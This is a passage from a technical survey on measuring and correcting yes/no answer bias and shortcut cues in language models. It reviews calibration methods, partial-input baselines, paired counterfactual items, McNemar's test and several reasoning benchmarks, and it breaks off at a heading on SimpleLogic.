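Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimated a model's answer bias by giving it an input with no content. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3 one review labelled Negative and one labelled Positive, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give Positive a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

Their correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability on content-free inputs, then picks the answer with the larger result. With two answers, this is equivalent to subtracting the content-free log-odds, here $\ln(0.618/0.382)=0.48$, from the input's log-odds. A review is then classified as positive only if P(Positive) exceeds 0.618. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

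A content-free path question is hard to write because, if the premise is "N/A", nothing links the two nodes and No is a sensible answer. The estimate would then mix the model's bias with correct reasoning.

Later methods estimate the bias from real questions instead.

| Correction | What it subtracts | Labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free | log-odds on an empty input | none | an empty input may be unlike the real ones |
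| Batch mean | average log-odds of the test items | none | fails when nearly all correct answers are the same |
| Held-out mean | average log-odds of a separate balanced set | about 100 items | applies only to similar items and prompts |

The weakness of the batch mean matters for generated tests such as the longer-chains set, where a perfect model would have positive log-odds on every question. Subtracting the average would change roughly half of its correct answers to No. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that the method lowers accuracy when the label shares are too extreme, and it removes only part of the estimated bias.

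Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared the three corrections in *RBCorr*. On yes/no reading comprehension questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 59.0% without correction, 70.8% with the content-free correction, 85.5% with the batch mean and 87.9% with the held-out mean. The model was therefore fairly capable, even though its uncorrected score was not far above chance.

Bhatt and Ivanova's earlier *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that an empty context gave an unreliable estimate of bias. With examples in the prompt, correcting with this estimate removed only 56% of the average bias on one dataset. On another, it produced a bias about as large in the opposite direction.

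These corrections also transfer poorly. In *RBCorr*, a correction estimated with one prompt kept at least 80% of its benefits with another prompt in only about 10% of cases. The rate was also about 10% for transfer between models, and 22% between datasets. A threshold chosen on short chains may therefore be wrong for long ones.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts the corrections to prompts whose examples change from question to question, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts them to answers of several tokens. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a variant that estimates a separate bias for each value of a known shortcut feature. For path questions, this could mean using one threshold for short premises and another for long ones.

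### A benchmark of 29 prompted models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) is the broadest recent study of answer bias in yes/no reasoning. Hasan et al. generated 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must", using 15 templates for 13 patterns of inference. Ten of the patterns are valid, such as inferring that Savir might be at the party because he is probably going to be there. The other three are invalid, such as inferring that something is probable because it might be true.

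Each question comes in an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the expected answer. Crossing validity with negation gives four groups of items. Hasan and colleagues average the two groups where Yes is correct and the two where No is correct, and take the lower average as the floor.

The study tested 29 models without fine-tuning them on the task. It switched off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it and used the first answer token, so the results describe immediate answers. Only nine models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest floor was 0.675.

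The table shows four of the models and a simple rule that accepts every inference. Balanced accuracy here is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Valid, affirmative (Yes) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, affirmative (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Floor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.818 | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 | 0.773 |
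| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.455 | 0.627 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.607 | 0.406 | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.548 | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 | 0.516 |
| Accept every inference | 0.733 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, almost always answers Yes. It answered Yes to 99.7% of the affirmative questions about valid inferences and 97% of those about invalid ones, so validity made almost no difference to its answers. This bias is hard to see from its accuracy of 54.8%, but it shows in its floor of 0.095.

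Because 11 of the 15 templates are valid, a model that accepted every inference would score 73%, and only five of the models did at least that well. Such a model would have no answer bias, since it would answer Yes to affirmative questions and No to negated ones. It would still be using a cue-based shortcut, because its answers would depend on the wording of the question and not on whether the inference is valid.

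A model with some sensitivity can still have a low floor if its answer bias is strong. Hasan and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the nine models as the only ones that exceed random chance. Seven of the other 20 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, have a balanced accuracy between 0.55 and 0.63. A threshold test on their log-odds could show how much of the problem is due to bias.

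A model can also have a bias that depends on the wording. One of the benchmark's invalid inferences is that two events will probably both happen because each one is probable. Qwen3 14B rejected it every time when the premises described two people at one event, but only 4% of the time when they described one person doing two things.

### Ambiguous questions with "not"

Some of the benchmark's negated questions have two readings. "Does it not follow that Savir might be there?" can ask literally whether the conclusion fails to follow, or it can ask for confirmation that the conclusion does follow. If the inference is valid, the answer is No on the first reading and Yes on the second. The benchmark's answer key uses the first reading. Accuracy across all models was 29% on this form, compared with 49% to 58% on the other negated forms.

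Hasan and colleagues compared questions using "incorrect" and "invalid" with questions using "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy averaged 52.3% with the prefixes and 33.6% with "not". Google's Gemma 4 12B fell from 77.6% to 13.7%, far below guessing. A model that couldn't evaluate the inferences would be unlikely to score so low, so Gemma probably evaluated them correctly but treated the questions as requests for confirmation.

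The labels for "Is it false that...?" are also open to dispute. If we know only that Savir might be at the party, we can't tell whether he probably will be, but the benchmark's expected answer is Yes, it is false. Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, after rounding, on questions about whether a conclusion is "valid" or "invalid", so its low score on negated questions about invalid inferences must come from the other wordings.

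Leaving out the negated questions avoids both problems. Ten models then have floors above 0.5, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.98. The strongest models look much better, but Qwen3 0.6B does even worse. Its floor falls to 0.03, so its bias towards Yes clearly does not depend on negation.

### Do untuned models lean towards Yes or No?

Models do not lean consistently towards Yes or No across studies. In the benchmark of Hasan and colleagues, 15 models leaned towards Yes and 14 towards No. The 12 models in *RBCorr* leaned moderately towards No on yes/no questions. In Bhatt and Ivanova's earlier study, all four model families leaned towards Yes on questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, but three of them leaned towards No on questions about briefly described situations.

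In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports that models tend towards answering No in English. He asked five models about legal texts, first as a choice between two named options, such as Valid and Void, and then as a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, the models answered No 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent named option, such as Void. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

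Braun's counts for "Do you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" suggest that four of the five models lean towards Yes, although he concludes that the models favour the word No whether it means agreement or disagreement. A consistent model would say Yes to exactly one of the two questions for each item, so its Yes answers should add up to 3,394, the number of English items. The total was 20% to 30% higher for four models and 2% lower for GPT-4o. The change in answers from named options to yes/no questions might instead reflect a preference for the option printed first, or a reluctance to accept the statement in the question.

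The same model can favour Yes on one set of items and No on another. The untuned Gemma 3 270M answered Yes to 30% of the items in Deshmukh and Gupta's five main sets but to 69% of those in the adversarial set. A published estimate of a model's answer bias is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it on the items being tested.

### Answer word, position and verdict

A preference for Yes may be a preference for the word itself, for the option printed first, or for affirming whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separates these by testing ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas.

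He asks whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it, so that Yes supports the action in one question and rejects it in the other. He also varies whether the prompt prints Yes or No first. Let $d_{YN}$ be the measured bias towards Yes when Yes comes first, and $d_{NY}$ the bias when No comes first. Both run from −1 to 1, and

$$\text{word bias}=\frac{d_{YN}+d_{NY}}{2},\qquad \text{position bias}=\frac{d_{YN}-d_{NY}}{2}$$

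With Yes printed first and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. This breaks down into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, so the model favoured both the word No and the option printed last.

To separate a bias toward a verdict from a bias toward a word, Huang replaces Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B and varies which label means what. With these labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no bias toward affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had seemed nearly unbiased in the yes/no test (−0.08), had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming. A bias against the word Yes may have cancelled out a bias toward affirming in the yes/no test, or the model may behave differently in the two formats.

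Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so these biases may differ in size on reasoning tasks. The same design also works for reasoning tasks, and is easier to use there because the correct answer is known.

### Measuring before fine-tuning and swapping the words

LoRA training starts from the untuned model's behaviour, so the evaluator should first run the log-odds test on that model, with the same prompts and items. Comparing the results before and after training shows what changed.

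| Change from untuned to fine-tuned model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| AUROC stays the same, average log-odds shift | Training changed the answer bias but not the sensitivity |
| AUROC rises, answers remain constant | The model learned something, but its threshold is misplaced |
| AUROC falls to about 0.5 | Training removed useful information from the model's output |
| AUROC is about 0.5 both times | Neither model separates Yes items from No items |

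Replacing the answer words can show whether the bias comes from the words. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, four of five models chose "positive" for 88% to 91% of sentences when the options were "positive" and "negative". When the options for the same task were "strong" and "weak", they chose "strong" for 47% to 59%.

Results are harder to interpret when a fine-tuned model is tested this way, because after thousands of examples with Yes and No it may ignore an instruction to use other words. A cleaner test is to train a second model on the same data with the two words swapped, so that Yes means "there is no path". If most training items have no path and the model has only learned which label is more common, its constant answer should change from No to Yes. If it stays No, a preference for the word itself is more likely. Each version needs several training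 runs because the constant answer can vary between runs.

### Calibration error is a poor test for shortcuts

Calibration also has a statistical meaning, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from their own. A model is well calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

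Calibration error can fail to detect even a model that always gives the same answer. If 20% of the correct answers are Yes, a model that always answers No with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. A model that relies on a shortcut cue is also perfectly calibrated if the cue predicts the correct answer 90% of the time and the model follows it with 90% confidence.

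In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) found that models can have low calibration error while relying heavily on apparent shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a news classification task, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-based, yet the calibration error was only 0.01.

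They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the pattern varies between tasks. On a grammar task, BERT had the highest share of shortcut-based predictions (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). On a question classification task, it again had the highest share (97%), but its calibration error was by far the highest (0.39). Their definition of a shortcut also includes some legitimate evidence, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review.

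## Removing premises and flipping the correct answer

All the scores so far use unmodified test items. Changing the input shows more directly what a model's answers depend on. A tester can remove the premises, which the model should need, or change details such as names, which should not affect the answer. The tester can also change a fact so that the correct answer flips, then check whether the model's answer flips too.

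### Training on the question alone

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe choosing which part to keep, removing the rest from the training and test items, and training and testing a new model on what is left. If the items are path questions and only "Does Mhb cause iqB?" remains, the model should have no information about the answer, so it should do no better than the majority baseline, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

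A model that sees only the question will do better than chance if the program that generates the items leaves a cue to the answer in the question's wording. If the program names the nodes alphabetically along a forward chain, as in "A causes B. B causes C.", the answer is Yes whenever the first letter in the question comes before the second in the alphabet. A model can then score 100% without seeing a premise. Naming the nodes at random removes this cue.

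Removing premises became well known as a method in natural language inference (NLI), where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers' writing habits explain much of the classifier's success. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

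Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten NLI datasets in the same way, and their model beat the majority baseline on six. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best reported result of 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it gave every item the most common label. A model should do this when the hypothesis carries no information about the label, but a training failure can produce the same result. One way to rule out a training failure is to add a cue, such as a particular word in most Yes questions, and check that the baseline learns to use it.

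A high score does not reveal which cue the model found, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out. Poliak and colleagues looked for give-away words by computing

$$p(\text{label}\mid\text{word})=\frac{\text{count}(\text{word},\text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}$$

If 90 of the 100 questions with a certain word have the answer Yes, the value is 0.9. The value is less reliable for rare words, because on balanced data a word that occurs in only three questions has a one in four chance of always appearing with the same answer. Gururangan and colleagues, who used a related measure, added 100 to the counts so that rare words would not dominate.

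With real-world content, a model may score well without using a cue, since it can answer questions such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" from general knowledge. For multiple-choice tests, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchMarker* that a model shown only the answer options may work out the question. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, the question is probably about recycling. *BenchMarker* therefore asks the model to guess the missing question, and counts a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess is wrong.

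### An audit of JustLogic

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a generated test that combines everyday sentences into logical arguments. The model must decide whether a statement is True, False or Uncertain given the premises. To check that general knowledge doesn't help, the researchers gave GPT-4 the statements without the premises. It scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance. On LogiQA 2.0, a collection of exam questions, it scored 52.1% without the premises, compared with 25% by chance.

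However, when Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the statements alone, it scored 63.2%, against a majority baseline of 35.0%. The classifier learned the patterns in this generator's output from the training items, while GPT-4 had general knowledge but little chance to learn those patterns. Prompting a model without premises therefore can't replace training a baseline on the statements alone.

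The classifier had learned to use the wording of the statements. The generator puts nearly all True and False statements into a set phrase, such as "The claim that ... holds true", but only 37.9% of Uncertain ones. A rule based only on whether such a phrase is present separates Uncertain from the other two answers with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 65% for always answering "not Uncertain".

Another cue depends on comparing the statement with its premises. True and False statements repeat or negate a sentence from the premises, while Uncertain ones come from elsewhere. The longest run of words that a statement shares with its premises averages about ten words for True and False statements but 2.5 for Uncertain ones. A rule based on this overlap and on phrases that signal negation gets 71.8% of all items right. If it can use the generator's own symbols, it gets 79.6% and outperforms seven of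 the ten language models in the study. A simple word-based classifier trained on the premises and statements together scored only 38.4%, compared with 63.2% from the statements alone, probably because the additional words obscured the cue.

Chen and colleagues then scored the models again on items where the overlap rule cannot help.

| | All items (%) | True and False items only (%) | Items the rule gets wrong (%) |
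|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| Human participants | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

They conclude that the cues inflate the weaker models' scores substantially but the strongest model's very little. Answer bias explains at least part of this. GPT-4o gets 93% of Uncertain items right but only 57% of True and 45% of False ones. Judging by the overlap rule's accuracy on each class, about nine in ten of the items the rule gets wrong are True or False. That mix alone would give GPT-4o its actual score of about 55% on those items, so its drop is not evidence that it used the overlap cue. DeepSeek R1 dropped about ten points further than its class accuracies predict, but it answered only a third of the test, so its subset is small.

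### What a partial-input score leaves open

A dataset may contain cues even if a partial-input baseline fails. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one to the premise and one to the hypothesis. For example, A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a model given only one part performs at chance, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. The d-separation example in the section on training has the same structure.

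Real data contains such patterns too. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. It solved 15% of the items the original baseline had missed. One of these items paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the extra word "camera". A person would not see a contradiction between the two, but children who look at cameras in the training captions are usually smiling.

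For path questions, the order rule is a cue of this kind. If the names are random and every premise is a forward chain, neither the question nor the premise alone shows whether the two name the nodes in the same order. A question-only model and a premise-only model would both stay at chance, while the order rule would score 100%. A tester therefore has to write down such rules and score them on the full items.

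Even if a partial-input baseline succeeds, the full model may still use the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% given only the hypothesis and 91% given the premise too. They picked 300 items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer, which would now be wrong on most of these items.

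The full model got 73% of the edited items right, but only 42% of those where the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the full model ignores its context. An earlier finding by Gururangan and colleagues is similarly inconclusive. One of their full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They attribute the gap to reliance on cues, but items without a giveaway word may also be harder to reason about.

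### Taking the premises away from a trained model

A more direct test of the fine-tuned model is to delete the premises at test time. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the results are hard to interpret because the model has never seen such an input. If it keeps its answer, it may have been ignoring the premises, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar format, since networks sometimes revert to a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, as described earlier.

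Elazar and colleagues instead replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen item. The new premise nearly always has nothing to do with the question, so the correct answer becomes a default such as "neutral". They count only items where the model did not give the default answer before the swap. For path questions with random names, the default is No, and the score is

$$\text{attentiveness}=\frac{\text{Yes answers that change to No after the swap}}{\text{Yes answers before the swap}}$$

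A model that always answers Yes scores 0. The score is undefined for a model that always answers No, because it gives no Yes answers to count.

A high score shows only that the model detected the swap. It might answer No whenever the names in the question are missing from the premise. A stricter version of the test uses a premise with the same names but a different graph. For "Does A cause C?", the tester could replace "A causes B. B causes C." with "C causes A. A causes B." Both names still appear, but there is no longer a path from A to C. As with reversed arrows, the tester has to recompute the label each time.

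Across ten datasets, Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. They also found that GPT-3 became less attentive when its prompt contained more solved examples, even though its accuracy on ordinary items improved.

Answer bias can make the results of JustLogic's swap test hard to interpret. After a swap, the correct answer is Uncertain, and GPT-4o-mini gave that answer on every item. But it already answered Uncertain on 68% of the original items, so this may partly reflect its bias. Llama3-8B scored 37% when marked against the original labels. Always answering Uncertain would score 35% and random guessing 33%, so we would need the model's answer counts after the swap to tell how often it answered Uncertain.

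### Changes that should not affect the answer

The tester renames the nodes, shuffles the statements or adds irrelevant ones, then reruns the same model and records how often its answer stays the same. The table shows three shortcuts applied to "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C?", and all three give Yes. The count rule gives Yes if the premise has fewer than three statements.

| Change | New premise and question | Constant Yes | Order rule | Count rule |
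|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the nodes | K causes R. R causes T. Does K cause T? | same | same | same |
| Shuffle the statements | B causes C. A causes B. Does A cause C? | same | changes | same |
| Add an irrelevant statement | A causes B. B causes C. X causes Y. Does A cause C? | same | same | changes |

As expected, the constant answer passes all three tests. The other two shortcuts each fail only the test that disturbs their cue.

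Counting changed answers is better than comparing accuracies. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the premises in JustLogic, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 3.3 for Llama3-8B. On 1,050 items, 2.8 points is a net gain of 29 correct answers. Only 29 answers could have changed, or hundreds could have changed and mostly cancelled out. In another test, they added irrelevant premises to 350 items, and the accuracy of six models changed by between −1.4 and +3.1 points. These results are reassuring, but they are also net changes and could hide many changed answers.

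If the model samples its answers, some will change even when the input does not, so the tester should also run the original items twice. The tester can also cause a failure by mistake. For example, adding "B causes D. D causes C." to a premise that already uses those names creates a path from B to C, which may change the correct answer. The next section covers Corr2Cause, a benchmark on which researchers have tried renaming and paraphrasing.

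### Pairs with opposite answers

The most informative changes reverse the correct answer while leaving most of the text alone. Negating the question did this in the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues described earlier. For path questions, the tester can instead change the facts or swap the two nodes in the question. The next table shows four pairs of original and changed problems. The same-chain rule gives Yes if any series of statements connects the two nodes, whichever way the arrows point.

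| Change | Item with answer Yes | Item with answer No | Constant Yes | Order rule | Same-chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the question | A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? | A causes B. B causes C. Does C cause A? | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Delete a link | A causes B. B causes C. C causes D. Does A cause D? | A causes B. C causes D. Does A cause D? | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
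| Reverse an arrow | A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? | A causes B. C causes B. Does A cause C? | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Reverse the question, with shuffled statements | B causes C. A causes B. Does A cause C? | B causes C. A causes B. Does C cause A? | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model gets both items right. A model that always answers Yes, or always answers No, gets four of the eight items right but none of the pairs, so its item accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. Guessing by coin flip gets, on average, half the items and a quarter of the pairs right. A model that answers Yes at random with probability $q$ gets an average of $q(1-q)$ of the pairs right, which is 9% at $q=0.9$ and never more than 25%.

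The order rule gets every pair right if the tester only reverses questions about forward chains, and the same-chain rule gets every pair right if the tester only deletes links. So it makes sense to report pair accuracy separately for each kind of change.

The scores for single items also limit pair accuracy, which can be no higher than the lower of Yes-accuracy and No-accuracy, and no lower than Youden's J (or 0, if J is negative). With a Yes-accuracy of 70% and a No-accuracy of 80%, pair accuracy must lie between 50% and 70%. If the two answers in a pair were independent, it would be 56%.

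It helps to count all four outcomes, not just the pairs with two correct answers. Suppose a model takes a test of 200 pairs.

| Answer to the Yes item | Answer to the No item | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 70 (both right) |
| Yes | Yes | 90 |
| No | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 20 (both wrong) |

The model gets both items right in 70 of the 200 pairs, a pair accuracy of 35%, and both wrong in 20. Getting both right more often than both wrong indicates sensitivity. The difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs, equals J: (70 − 20)/200 = 0.25. The model also answers Yes to both items far more often than No to both, which is answer bias.

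Pair accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose every chain has two statements, the tester reverses the question in every pair, and half the premises have their statements in reverse order. The order rule then gets both items right in half the pairs and both wrong in the rest. Its pair accuracy is 50%, twice the 25% expected from random guessing, but its J is 0.

### McNemar's test

When a model answers the same items before and after a change, the two sets of results are not independent, so the usual test for comparing two percentages does not apply. McNemar's test uses only the items whose result differs between the two conditions. If $u$ items are right only before the change and $v$ only after it, the statistic is

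$$\chi^2=\frac{(u-v)^2}{u+v}$$

If the change has no effect on accuracy, $u$ and $v$ should be about equal, and a test statistic above 3.84 has a probability of about 5%. When $u + v$ is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each item counted in $u$ or $v$ as a fair coin toss and computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after shuffling. It gets 825 right both times, 45 right only before, 20 right only after, and 110 wrong both times. Accuracy falls from 87% to 84.5%. McNemar's statistic is 25²/65 = 9.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. A test that treated the two sets of answers as independent would give a p-value of about 0.11 and miss the effect.

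The same formula applies to pairs with opposite correct answers. In the example with 200 pairs, comparing the 90 pairs answered Yes twice with the 20 answered No twice tests for answer bias. Comparing the 70 pairs with two correct answers with the 20 with two wrong ones tests for sensitivity. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce. These tests all assume that the pairs are independent, so many pairs from one graph provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

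McNemar's test can also compare two models, or a model and a constant answer. Balepur and colleagues use it to check that language models detect flawed exam questions better than always answering "flawed" or always answering "not flawed". When one answer is more common in the test set, however, this comparison has the same weakness as accuracy. The weak reasoner from the earlier example is right on 105 items where "always No" is wrong, and wrong on 170 where "always No" is right. The statistic is 15.4, so by this measure the reasoner is significantly worse than a model that ignores the questions.

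### Contrast sets

Pairs can be extended to larger groups. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of items within a small distance of an original item, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. For sets of two items with opposite answers, consistency is the same as pair accuracy. Random guessing gets all $k$ yes/no items right with probability $1/2^k$, which is about 6% for four items.

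The definition doesn't require the labels to differ. If all the edits leave the answer at Yes, a model that always answers Yes is perfectly consistent. To detect constant answers, each set therefore needs at least one Yes item and one No item.

### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs differently, putting one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test set. Both questions concern the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and monsoon season. In this example, one question is whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during monsoon season (No), and the other is whether monsoon season causes an increase in both umbrella sales and traffic jams (Yes). A model will get a test question wrong if it repeats the answer it learned for the most similar training question.

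If the benchmark contained only such triples, the first question would always have the answer No, and a model could answer from the form of the question alone. The benchmark therefore includes an equal number of triples with the opposite answers, such as typing practice, typing speed and city budget week, where the first event causes the second and the third is irrelevant. Wang, Zhu and Li also write half the pairs as statements to judge instead of questions, so that a model can't rely on one phrasing.

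The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. The first trained the model only on the answers. The second also trained it to write short reasoning steps before the answer. The third began like the second but gradually dropped the reasoning steps from the loss, starting with the earliest words, to encourage the model to reason internally. The test sets cover three causal structures, with 1,000 questions each.

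| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually dropped from the loss | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang, Zhu and Li take the low scores after answer-only training as a sign that the model relies on similar wording. But a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would score close to 0%, and the answer-only model did about as well as the untuned model, so it may have learned very little. Its score of 52.4% on the common-cause questions is also consistent with giving the same answer to almost every question, since half the correct answers are Yes. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

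The large gains from training on reasoning could come from memorisation rather than better causal reasoning. The reasoning steps describe the causal structure of the events, for example that there is no causal path from the first event to the second and that the third accounts for their connection. A model that remembers this structure from training can answer the other question about the same events. Keeping both questions about some triples out of the training data would test this explanation and make it possible to compute pair accuracy.

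The researchers also trained the two reasoning models with a fixed, irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 points for the other. The researchers interpreted the smaller drop as a sign that the second model relied less on surface wording. But because the passage was in the training examples, the drop also reflects what the models learned from the altered data, which would not be the case in a test that changed only the input to a finished model.

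CausalFlip also differs from path questions in that its prompts contain no premises, so the model has to know or guess how the events are related. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can follow a causal graph described in the text.

### Cues that survive pairing

Pairs do not help if the edit itself reveals the answer. Suppose a tester creates every No item by changing "B causes C" to "B does not cause C". A model can then get every pair right by answering No whenever it sees the word "not".

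BERT scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that surface cues accounted for the entire result. On a new version of the test that balanced the cues, every model they tried scored at chance. The strongest cue was "not", according to *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020).

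Deleting a premise also leaves clues to the answer. In the earlier pair with the deleted link, the Yes item has three statements and the No item has two, so the number of statements predicts the answer. One remedy is to start from "A causes B. B causes C. C causes D. X causes Y." and delete one statement in each version. Deleting "X causes Y" keeps the answer to "Does A cause D?" at Yes, and deleting "B causes C" changes it to No. Both versions now have three statements, but the Yes version contains four different names and the No version six, so a model could count names instead.

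A sturdier design uses each premise with both answers and each question with both answers.

| | Does A cause C? | Does C cause A? |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B. B causes C. | Yes | No |
| C causes B. B causes A. | No | Yes |

Neither the premise nor the question predicts the answer by itself, so partial-input baselines must score 50%. The order rule still gets all four items right, but shuffling the statements in half of the sets reduces its score to 50%. Each fix deals with the cues someone has thought of and may introduce others. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing all contradictions that contain the word "no". The word then appears mostly in items with the other two labels, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

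Srikanth and Rudinger checked their edited items with a simple word-based model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. It got 16% of the edited SNLI items right, well below chance, partly because they had selected many items that the same model answered correctly before the label changed. The model was also trained only on unedited data, so it could not learn what the edits looked like. The result shows that the old word cues no longer work, but it does not rule out new cues introduced by the edits.

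A stronger check is to train simple models on the pairs themselves:

- Put both members of each pair on the same side of the split between training and test items, so that a model can't match one to the other.
- Train one model on the questions, one on the premises, and one on simple features of the whole item, such as its length, the number of names and the presence of "not".
- Score each of them by item and by pair. An item accuracy clearly above 50% means that a cue has survived.

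If a cue turns up, the tester still has to check whether the fine-tuned model uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that look for errors in records of other AI systems' work, moves one cue while leaving the error where it is, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. For path questions, the tester could add "X does not cause Y" to premises whose answer is Yes. The path from the first node to the second is still there, so if the model switches to No, it is reacting to the word "not".

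## Testing on problems built differently from the training set

Balancing a test's labels removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, but it leaves every other regularity of the generator in place. For example, following the order rule still gives the right answer on every item in a balanced test made only of forward chains.

A small formula shows what a different test has to change. Suppose a cue agrees with the correct answer on a fraction $a$ of the items, and a model follows the cue on a share $m$ of the items and answers the rest correctly. Then

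$$\text{accuracy}=1-m(1-a)$$

If $a=1$, accuracy is 100% whatever $m$ is. If $a=0.5$, a model that always follows the cue scores 50%, and one that follows it half the time scores 75%. An out-of-distribution test, whose items are built differently from the training items, can therefore expose reliance on a cue only if the test lowers $a$, and even a test that looks very unfamiliar may leave $a$ at 1.

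### SimpleLogic

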